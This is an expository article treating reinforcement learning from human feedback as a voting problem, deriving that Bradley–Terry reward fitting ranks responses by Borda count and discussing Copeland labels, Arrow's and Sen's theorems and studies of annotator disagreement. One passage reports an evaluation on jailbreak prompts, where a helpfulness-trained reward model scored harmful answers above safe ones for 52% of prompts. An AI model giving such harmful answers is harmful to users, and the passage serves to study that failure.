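# Axioms for learning from human preferences: what an aligned aggregation procedure should satisfy

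## Why learning from human comparisons is a way of combining votes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Its developers then show annotators pairs of its answers, ask which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones they picked. Annotators often disagree, but the developers end up with one model, so the training procedure combines many judgments into one.

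Social choice theory is the mathematical study of procedures for combining votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, it goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who argued about how to run elections. In the twentieth century, the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern method, which is to write down the properties a good procedure should have and then prove which procedures have them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applied that method to RLHF, and several other groups made the same connection at about the same time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results.

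### From comparisons to a trained model

People are much better at recognising a good answer than at writing down what makes answers good, so RLHF starts from comparisons rather than a list of rules. For a prompt x and two responses y and y', P(y ≻ y') is the share of annotators who prefer y to y'. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer y, then P(y ≻ y') = 0.6. Developers never observe this share exactly. They have only a sample, with a few response pairs for each prompt and choices from a few annotators, sometimes only one, for each pair.

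To get from the sample to responses that nobody has judged, developers fit a reward model, a function r that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a fixed prompt it assumes

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

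Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Annotators split evenly between two responses with equal rewards. When the rewards differ by 1, 73% of annotators prefer the response with the higher reward, and when they differ by 3, 95% do. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these percentages.

Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this assumption. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss, a sum over all recorded comparisons in which an annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻ on prompt x:

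$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

If the model scores the preferred response higher by 1, the comparison adds 0.31 to the loss. Equal scores add 0.69, and scoring the preferred response lower by 1 adds 1.31. The loss keeps growing as the preferred response falls further below the other.

The last step changes the language model itself. Seen mathematically, the language model is a policy π, a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π_base:

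$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π/π_base). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. The penalty limits how far the trained model drifts from the starting model, and a larger β loosens that limit. If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each response would be proportional to its old probability times exp(β·r(y)). A reward gap of 1 between two responses would then multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 148 when β = 5. As Halpern and colleagues point out, an error that looks minor in the reward model can become a large change in what the language model writes.

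### Two readings of a split vote

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer y to y', and these are the only two responses. The loss is smallest when σ(r(y) − r(y')) = 0.6, so the fitted reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Two different populations could produce these comparisons, and therefore the same fitted reward. In one, y is better, and each annotator tries to pick the better response and succeeds 60% of the time. In the other, 60 people firmly prefer y and 40 firmly prefer y'.

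If the first story is true, training estimates one true reward from annotators' noisy judgments. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method from a statistical standpoint, the standard preference model implicitly assumes this, since it treats all annotators as sharing one latent preference mechanism. Condorcet's jury theorem is the classic argument for trusting majorities under such conditions. If voters judge a question of fact independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

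In an example from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. Asking more annotators won't show which reply is correct. For the same paper, 15,000 people in five countries chose among responses written to express different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. Ge and colleagues argue that estimation is the wrong way to frame such cases, because people can legitimately value different things, and that the axiomatic approach may suit the problem better. Training then combines people's preferences, and the loss function acts as a voting rule even if no one intended it to. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) describes training this way and identifies the rule behind the Bradley–Terry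 loss as the Borda count. Political theorists have an older dispute along the same lines, which List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, describe as a disagreement over whether political outcomes should be right or fair.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagree in two datasets where several people judged every pair of responses: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four annotators for each, and HelpSteer2, with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators for each. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers then read samples of the divergent pairs and classified the causes, allowing more than one per pair. Differences of taste about length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases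 and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and ambiguous prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences. However, they assigned the causes by their own judgment, and the three who labelled the same 50 examples from each dataset agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

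A rate of disagreement doesn't by itself show whether annotators have different standards or make mistakes in applying the same one. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups of annotators in MultiPref, screened experts and ordinary crowd workers, on the 2,885 pairs where the two annotators within each group agreed with each other. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. They may have different standards, but four independent annotators who share one standard and apply it correctly 82% of the time would produce about the same figure, leaving ties aside.

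A better test is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a very small sample, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that some annotators have no settled view and answer because the task requires it. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

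Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked directly for stable personal tastes. They split each person's reward into a shared part and a personal deviation. Deleting the deviations changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by less than a tenth of a percentage point on one large dataset, and including them gave no reliable gain on a second. The method did recover strong tastes that they had planted artificially, so any tastes it missed were weak or took a different form from the planted ones.

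None of this implies a single truth, since a person can waver from day to day and still differ from other people on average. But it does mean that the measured P(y ≻ y') mixes preferences with a good deal of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues find that the inconsistency is biased in particular directions, so larger samples will not necessarily remove that noise.

### What an axiom is

In social choice theory, a profile is the full list of the annotators' rankings of the responses, and an aggregation rule takes a profile and returns a collective ranking. A rule that returns rewards also fits this definition, because sorting the responses by reward gives a ranking. The profile is an idealisation, since real annotators compare only some pairs of responses and don't give complete rankings. This does not weaken negative results, because if a rule fails even when given everyone's complete ranking,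 missing data can't explain the failure.

A profile also contains information that the pairwise shares leave out. If half the annotators rank three responses a ≻ b ≻ c and the other half rank them c ≻ b ≻ a, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them a ≻ c ≻ b and half b ≻ c ≻ a. But b is nobody's first choice in the first population, while half the annotators rank it first in the second.

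An axiom is a precisely stated property that a rule should have on every profile. Axioms in this sense need not be self-evident, and people dispute which ones are worth having, especially in model training. A simple example is anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if two annotators swap rankings. Some combinations of axioms single out one rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for choices between two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible profile, treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and responds positively to changes in votes.

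The axioms that matter most for RLHF are easiest to see on a small case. Let a be a religious reply to the grieving user, b a secular one and c a bare list of counselling services. Three annotators rank them as follows:

- Annotator 1: a ≻ b ≻ c
- Annotator 2: b ≻ a ≻ c
- Annotator 3: b ≻ c ≻ a

All three annotators prefer b to c, so P(b ≻ c) = 1. A rule satisfies unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, if it ranks one response above another whenever every annotator does. Such a rule must rank b above c here, but unanimity alone doesn't determine where a ranks.

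Response b also beats a, by two annotators to one. This makes b a Condorcet winner, a response that beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

In the remaining pair, a beats c by two to one, so the ranking b ≻ a ≻ c agrees with the majority on all three pairs. A rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency if it returns such a ranking whenever one exists and the rule is able to output it. Ge and colleagues include the second condition in their definition, and it matters because a reward model may be too simple to express every ranking. Suppose the reward were a fixed multiple of a response's length, and b were longer than a but shorter than c. Such a reward could rank the responses only from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest, so it could not put b first. A rule limited to such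 rewards would therefore not violate pairwise majority consistency on this profile, whichever ranking it returned.

Since an axiom covers every profile, a single profile on which a rule breaks it is a complete refutation, and researchers are free to construct that profile by hand. Take the rule that ranks responses by how many annotators put them first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters:

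| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| 7 | a ≻ c ≻ b |
| 7 | b ≻ c ≻ a |
| 6 | c ≻ b ≻ a |

Response a has eight first places, b has seven and c has six, so the rule returns a ≻ b ≻ c. But 13 of the 21 voters prefer c to b, 13 prefer b to a, and 13 prefer c to a, so pairwise majority consistency requires the reverse, c ≻ b ≻ a. This one example is enough to prove that counting first places fails the axiom. Proving that a rule satisfies an axiom is harder, because the proof has to cover every case, and 21 voters can rank three responses in about 22 quadrillion ways.

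A constructed profile does not show how often the failure occurs in practice. Halpern and colleagues concede that they do not expect unanimity to be common. They care about it because a rule that overrides unanimous agreement ignores the strongest signal of consensus that annotators can send.

Sometimes the majorities do not form a ranking at all. Go back to the three annotators and let the second change from b ≻ a ≻ c to c ≻ a ≻ b:

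| Share | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| P(a ≻ b) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| P(b ≻ c) | 1 | 2/3 |
| P(c ≻ a) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Two thirds now prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a, so three people with perfectly consistent rankings have produced a Condorcet cycle. There is no Condorcet winner, and any ranking of the three responses goes against a two-thirds majority on at least one pair. Bradley–Terry noise around a single true reward cannot produce a cycle in the population's preferences, because the model makes P(y ≻ y') greater than one half exactly when r(y) > r(y'), and the cycle would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a).

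## Standard reward learning as a Borda count

Many populations do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, even when their majority preferences form no cycle. Minimising the logistic loss still usually returns a reward for each response. If the reward model can assign any number to each response, and the data reflect the whole population, those rewards rank the responses by their Borda counts.

Borda's method asks each voter to rank all m candidates. A voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and so on down to zero for the last. If the voters are annotators and the candidates are responses, a response earns one point from an annotator for every response the annotator ranks below it. The average number of points y earns per annotator is therefore the sum of P(y ≻ z) over all other responses z. Dividing this sum by m − 1 gives the Borda score, the probability that a random annotator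 prefers y to another response drawn at random. The division doesn't change the order of the responses, so the points are enough for what follows.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses a ≻ b ≻ c and the other 40% rank them b ≻ c ≻ a.

| Response | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
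| b | 0.4 | – | 1 | 1.4 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Response b wins, although 60% of annotators ranked response a first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with five people choosing among colours, and calls the outcome counterintuitive.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda points

Fix a prompt, and assume that every pair of responses has the same weight in the data. The logistic loss is then, up to a constant factor,

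$$L(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

where the sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of responses appears twice, once for the annotators on each side. At a minimum, the derivative with respect to every reward is zero. For each other response z, the reward r(y) appears in two terms. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), which equals σ(−t), so together the two terms contribute

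$$-P(y \succ z)\big[1 - \sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] + P(z \succ y)\,\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$$

Since P(y ≻ z) and P(z ≻ y) add up to 1, this simplifies to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z). Adding up over all z and setting the result to zero gives the first-order condition, which the fitted rewards r* must satisfy for every y:

$$\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = \sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r^*(y) - r^*(z)\big)$$

The left side is the number of Borda points y earns, and the right side is the number the fitted model predicts. So the model matches every response's total, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

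Let f(t) be the sum of σ(t − r*(z)) over all responses z, this time including y itself. At t = r*(y), the term for y is σ(0) = 1/2, so f(r*(y)) equals the Borda points of y plus one half. The function f is the same for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. One response therefore has more Borda points than another exactly when it has the higher reward.

In the 60/40 profile, setting the reward of c to 0 and solving the equations gives a reward of 1.24 for a and 1.55 for b.

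| Pair | True share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| P(a ≻ b) | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| P(a ≻ c) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| P(b ≻ c) | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The predictions for a add up to 1.2, as they must. But the model predicts that most annotators prefer b to a, when in fact most prefer a to b.

The proof assumes that a minimum exists, but sometimes there is none. If a were everyone's first choice, the loss would keep falling as the reward of a grew without limit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, which guarantees exactly one minimum. The penalty adds λr(y) to the derivative, so λt + f(t) replaces f(t) in the last step. This function is also strictly increasing, so the order stays the same.

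The first-order condition is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating tournament players. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that the preference shares came from a Bradley–Terry model. According to the same survey, Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009) stated the result in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*. Siththaranjan and colleagues later restated it for RLHF, and credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar earlier results.

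Siththaranjan and colleagues' version of the result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator received. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness judgments and 25% for the model trained on both. The 25% figure is consistent with a Borda count over the two criteria, but almost any way of averaging them would also give a figure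 between 4% and 52%.

Their simulation is a closer test because its Borda scores are known. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options up to 0.8 were worth that number to everyone, while options above 0.8 were worth double their number to half the population and nothing to the other half. The options above 0.8 had the highest average value, but half the population ranked them last, so their Borda scores were about the same as those of options worth only 0.4. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores, not the average values.

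### Which axioms the Borda count satisfies

The Borda count satisfies unanimity. If everyone prefers y to y', then anyone who prefers y' to some third response also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as y' against every third response, and it takes the full point when the two meet. (This relies on each response having its own free reward. A reward model limited to fixed features can violate even unanimity.)

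The count also satisfies monotonicity, which means that a response cannot fall in the final ranking if some annotators move it up and change nothing else. Moving it up gives it more points and never adds points to the others. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists both properties for the rule that picks the response with the most Borda points.

Borda violates Condorcet consistency on the 60/40 profile. Response a beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, but b gets the top reward. Borda also violates pairwise majority consistency on this profile, because it returns b ≻ a ≻ c even though a ≻ b ≻ c agrees with the majority on all three pairs.

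The losing majority can be much larger than 60%. Suppose a share q of annotators rank a first and b second, and everyone else ranks b first and a last. With m responses, a gets q(m − 1) points and b gets (m − 1) − q, so b wins whenever q is below (m − 1)/m. This means a can lose when just under two thirds of annotators rank it first among three responses, or when 89% rank it first among ten.

Choosing b is defensible, though, because nobody in the 60/40 profile ranks it last, while 40% rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, so it tends to pick a compromise and rank divisive responses lower. Critics object that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. Critics also object that the order of a and b depends on where annotators place c, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem.

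The mathematician H. Peyton Young showed in 1974 what the Borda count offers in return. He considered rules that choose one or more winners for a group of voters of any size, and proved that Borda is the only one with these four properties:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all alternatives alike.
- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, the rule chooses that voter's favourite.
- Cancellation: if every pair of alternatives splits the voters evenly, the rule chooses all of them.
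- Consistency: if two separate groups have some winners in common, the combined group chooses exactly those common winners.

Consistency is the property that conflicts with Condorcet consistency, and no rule that treats annotators alike and responses alike can satisfy both. Suppose two annotators in a group of three rank a ≻ b ≻ c and the other ranks b ≻ a ≻ c, so a is their Condorcet winner. A second group of six has two annotators for each of the rankings a ≻ c ≻ b, c ≻ b ≻ a and b ≻ a ≻ c. This group is symmetrical between the three responses, so such a rule must choose all three. Consistency then requires the nine annotators together to choose a. But five of the nine prefer b to a, and five prefer b to c, so Condorcet consistency requires b. Borda chooses a, with 11 points to 10 for b and 6 for c.

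### How often annotators compare each pair

The proof relied on equal weights for all pairs. If annotators compare y with z n(y, z) times, the first-order condition becomes

$$\sum_{z \neq y} n(y,z)\,\big[P(y \succ z) - \sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))\big] = 0$$

The function f now differs between responses, so the rewards may no longer rank them in Borda order. In the 60/40 profile, suppose annotators compare the pair {a, b} k times as often as {a, c} or {b, c}. When k = 2, the solution gives a and b equal rewards. When k > 2, a ranks first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

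Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, examined which axioms such fitted models satisfy before the technique became standard for chatbots. They covered a broad class of models, including Bradley–Terry, in which people choose by comparing noisy estimates of value. They proved that the fitted rewards satisfy monotonicity and a form of Pareto efficiency. This form applies only when one response also does at least as well as the other against every third response, which is a demanding condition.

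The models also failed two other axioms, pairwise majority consistency and separability. Separability requires that if y ranks above y' in each of two datasets, it also does so when they are pooled. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that the counterexample for majority consistency relies on comparing some pairs more often than others. Comparing every pair equally often would not solve the problem, because majority consistency also fails on the 60/40 profile, where the numbers are equal. With equal numbers, the Bradley–Terry model does satisfy separability, because pooling then adds up the Borda points.

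Developers often draw the responses for a pair at random from a language model. If they draw the two independently, each pair's expected frequency is proportional to the product of the two responses' probabilities, and the proof still works with a weighted Borda score. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem in this form, where the score of a response y is the probability that an annotator prefers y to a response drawn from the model. In the 60/40 profile, b then beats a only if c makes up more than a fifth of the model's responses. Near-duplicates can also change the result, since extra versions of c would help b.

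### Majority-vote labels and single annotators

Combining the judgments of each pair before fitting the reward model can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority verdict, treating the minority as noise. Suppose for now that this verdict always matches the population's majority. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 1 or 0, and the same proof applies. A response's total is now the number of other responses it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score. In the 60/40 profile, a scores 2, b scores 1 and c scores 0.

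With this change, both majority axioms hold. A Condorcet winner beats all m − 1 other responses, so it alone gets the highest Copeland score. When the majorities form a ranking, the Copeland scores run from m − 1 down to 0 in the same order. Unanimity also holds, because if everyone prefers y to y', then y beats y' and everything that y' beats. The drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority.

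But the majority among a few annotators will not always match the population's. When 60% of people prefer a to b, a random panel of three has a majority for a 64.8% of the time, and a panel of five 68.3% of the time. If developers collected many such majority labels for each pair in the 60/40 profile, b would still win with panels of three, by 1.35 points to 1.30, but a would win with panels of five, by 1.37 to 1.32. A panel of one gives Borda exactly, and larger panels shift the rule gradually towards Copeland.

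Xiao and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about single annotators. They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of distinct responses to a prompt. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and a single annotator's choices may form a cycle. Under this assumption every recorded share is 1 or 0, so standard reward learning is the Copeland rule and satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency. It does not satisfy unanimity as they define it. If the recorded choices are a over b, b over c and c over a, the only vote between a and b favours a, yet all three rewards are equal. They suggest this theorem explains why RLHF works well in practice despite doing poorly on the axioms.

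Their proof has a gap. It starts from the first-order condition, but a Condorcet winner in this data wins all m − 1 of its comparisons, and the predicted total is always less than m − 1 because σ is always below 1. So no minimum exists in exactly the cases the theorem is about. The penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues use fixes this and gives the order stated in the theorem. The size of the differences in reward then depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which the developers choose.

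A more serious problem is that when only one person votes on a pair, that vote counts as the majority, even if most of the population disagrees. In the 60/40 population, a wins a majority against each of the other responses. But if we draw one annotator at random for each of the three pairs, the recorded votes make a the Condorcet winner only 36% of the time. They make b the Condorcet winner 40% of the time and form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The theorem holds for every one of these datasets because it concerns only the recorded votes.

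In support of the assumption, Xiao and colleagues point out that a second annotator would double the cost of labelling. They also cite OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, in which each annotator ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons. But someone who ranks responses cannot produce a cycle, and if that person is the only voter on the prompt, recovering the ranking is an easy test for a voting rule. A dataset with two responses and one annotator for each prompt satisfies the assumption, but the theorem then implies only that the fitted reward agrees with that annotator's one choice. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 do not satisfy the assumption, because they have three to five annotators for each pair.

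The assumption also leaves out generalisation. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so if thousands of similar prompts each come with one person's choice, the model has to fit all those choices together, and their average is close to the population share. This restores the conditions of the Borda theorem, even though each pair had only one annotator. Xiao and colleagues' result is therefore a weak explanation for the success of RLHF. They call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental", a by-product of labelling costs, and recommend majority labels wherever developers have several annotators for each pair.

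### What the trained model inherits

The language model learns the Borda order only in relation to where it started. At the exact optimum, KL-regularised training reweights each response by exp(β·r(y)), so

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y)} > \frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y')} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Borda}(y) > \mathrm{Borda}(y')$$

The response with the highest Borda score grows by the largest factor, but it need not end up as the most likely one. Take the rewards fitted to the 60/40 profile with equal numbers of comparisons, and a starting model that writes a half of the time:

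| Response | Starting model | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| b | 25% | 37% | 70% |
| c | 25% | 8% | 0.03% |

At β = 1, b becomes about 50% more likely and a only 10% more likely, but a is still the most common response. At β = 5, b is more common than a. As β grows further, the model approaches a rule that always answers with b. Kim and colleagues describe RLHF without the KL penalty as this kind of rule.

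Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the logistic loss with (1/β)·log(π/π_base). If the model is flexible enough to reach the minimum of this loss, the ratios π/π_base also follow the Borda order.

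## Arrow's impossibility theorem applied to reward learning

In the 60/40 profile, 60% of annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 40% rank b ≻ c ≻ a. Standard reward learning puts b first. Suppose the 60% group then changes only where it ranks c, reporting a ≻ c ≻ b.

| Response | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| b | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Response a now ranks above b, although nobody changed their mind about a and b. P(a ≻ b) is 0.6 in both profiles, but the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts 0.42 before the change and 0.63 after it.

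The axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this by requiring the collective order of two responses to depend only on how each annotator orders those two. Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem shows how hard this axiom is to satisfy.

### The theorem and a short proof

Arrow considered rules that turn a profile into a collective ranking, possibly with ties. He proved that if there are at least three responses and a finite number of annotators, no rule has all four of these properties:

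- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile.
- Unanimity: if every annotator prefers one response to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as defined above.
- No dictator: there is no annotator whose preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others report.

*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) points out that almost every voting rule in use has all of these properties except independence. The same is true of reward learning when each response has its own free reward, so the theorem guarantees that independence fails on some profile. Using majority-vote labels doesn't prevent this. If three annotators rank a ≻ b ≻ c, c ≻ a ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a, all three responses have equal Copeland scores. If the last annotator switches to b ≻ a ≻ c, then a beats both of the others and moves above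 b, although nobody's order of a and b has changed.

The proof below is the first in John Geanakoplos's *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005). It shows that any rule that satisfies the other conditions has a dictator.

If every annotator puts b either first or last, the collective ranking must also put b first or last, even if the annotators disagree about which. Suppose it didn't. Then it would put some response a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as another response c. Now suppose every annotator moves c to just above a. Since b is at the top or bottom of each annotator's ranking, this changes nobody's order of a and b, or of b and c. By independence, the collective order of those pairs stays the same, so a is still at least as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, so unanimity requires c to be above a, which is a contradiction.

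Suppose every annotator ranks b last, so that b is also last in the collective ranking. The annotators then move b from last place to first, one at a time. Once they have all done so, b is first in the collective ranking. Since b can never be in the middle of that ranking along the way, one annotator's move must take it straight from last to first. We call this annotator k.

| Profile | Annotators before k | Annotator k | Annotators after k | Collective ranking |
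|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b first | b last | b last | b last |
| 2 | b first | b first | b last | b first |
| 3 | b first | a ≻ b ≻ c | b last | a ≻ b ≻ c |

In profile 3, the other annotators may order a and c however they like. Everyone orders a and b as in profile 1, where b was collectively last, so a is collectively above b. Everyone orders b and c as in profile 2, where b was collectively first, so b is collectively above c. Therefore a is collectively above c, however the others order the two. By independence, this holds whenever k prefers a to c. The same argument works for any two responses other than b, so k dictates the order of all such pairs.

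That leaves the pairs that include b. Repeating the argument with c in place of b shows that some annotator dictates the order of a and b. That annotator must be k, because the collective order of a and b reversed between profiles 1 and 2, and only k's ranking changed. The same reasoning covers every other pair that includes b, so k is a dictator.

### Does the theorem rule out universal alignment?

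Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet all of his conditions. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF and drew a different conclusion, that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating all annotators equally. The theorem doesn't establish how many rules treat annotators equally, and many do, including Borda, Copeland and counting first places.

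These rules can disagree, as Mishra shows with this profile: 30% rank a ≻ b ≻ c, 45% rank b ≻ c ≻ a and 25% rank c ≻ a ≻ b. Mishra names a as the winner on first places, but b has the most, with 45%. A runoff between the top two does choose a, by 55% to 45%. Two developers with identical data could therefore train different models, which is a good reason for them to publish their voting rule with the model, as Mishra recommends. The example is enough to support that recommendation without Arrow's theorem.

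The stronger claim, that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, rests on a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen proved that no rule can accept every profile of preferences, satisfy unanimity and give at least two people the final say over a private matter of their own. In his example, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then Prude, then Lewd. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then Lewd, then nobody. If Prude decides whether Prude reads it, "nobody" beats "Prude". If Lewd decides whether Lewd reads it, "Lewd" beats "nobody". Both prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by unanimity "Prude" beats "Lewd", which completes a cycle.

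Mishra's version replaces the book with three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. One annotator ranks them complicated ≻ fascist ≻ not fascist, and the other ranks them not fascist ≻ complicated ≻ fascist. Sen's theorem requires at least two people to have a final say, but Mishra gives the second annotator the final say on both "complicated" versus "fascist" and "complicated" versus "not fascist". Letting the first annotator decide between "complicated" and "fascist" would not create a conflict either, because both annotators prefer "complicated". The second annotator's ranking would still respect each annotator's decision and the only preference they share.

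Sen's theorem is correct, but it doesn't support Mishra's conclusion that RLHF will misalign a model with every user in some respect. The theorem proves that a conflict exists for at least one profile of preferences, not for every profile or every user. It also concerns a single outcome that everyone shares, whereas a chatbot can give two users different answers. Separate answers remove the conflict unless users care about what other people are told, as Prude and Lewd in Sen's example each care about what the other reads. Mishra similarly recommends aligning models with particular groups.

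*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), calls results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Its more important reason is that worst-case results can be too pessimistic about the preferences people actually have. Arrow's theorem doesn't show how often independence fails in real data. The theorem already applies once a reward model ranks three responses to one prompt, so the review is less convincing when it objects that elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of responses and changes during training. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model with good properties need not produce a policy with those properties, so even a perfect ranking would not guarantee a good policy.

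### Restricting preferences, measuring strength and randomising

One way around the theorem is to restrict the profiles the rule must accept. Suppose a, b and c are a short, a medium and a long answer, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. These preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities never form a cycle when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. Ranking responses by majority therefore satisfies independence and unanimity without a dictator.

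Restricting preferences to single-peaked ones does not make standard reward learning satisfy Arrow's independence. The 60/40 profile is already single-peaked, with the responses in the order a, b, c. If the 40% group changes from b ≻ c ≻ a to b ≻ a ≻ c, the profile stays single-peaked and everyone still ranks a and b the same way, but a rises from 1.2 points to 1.6 and overtakes b, which stays at 1.4. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) finds that the Borda count satisfies independence only on small sets of permitted rankings, which allow few possible winners. So developers would need to change the rule as well as restrict the preferences. They would also need annotators' preferences to fit the restriction, but length was only one of several causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

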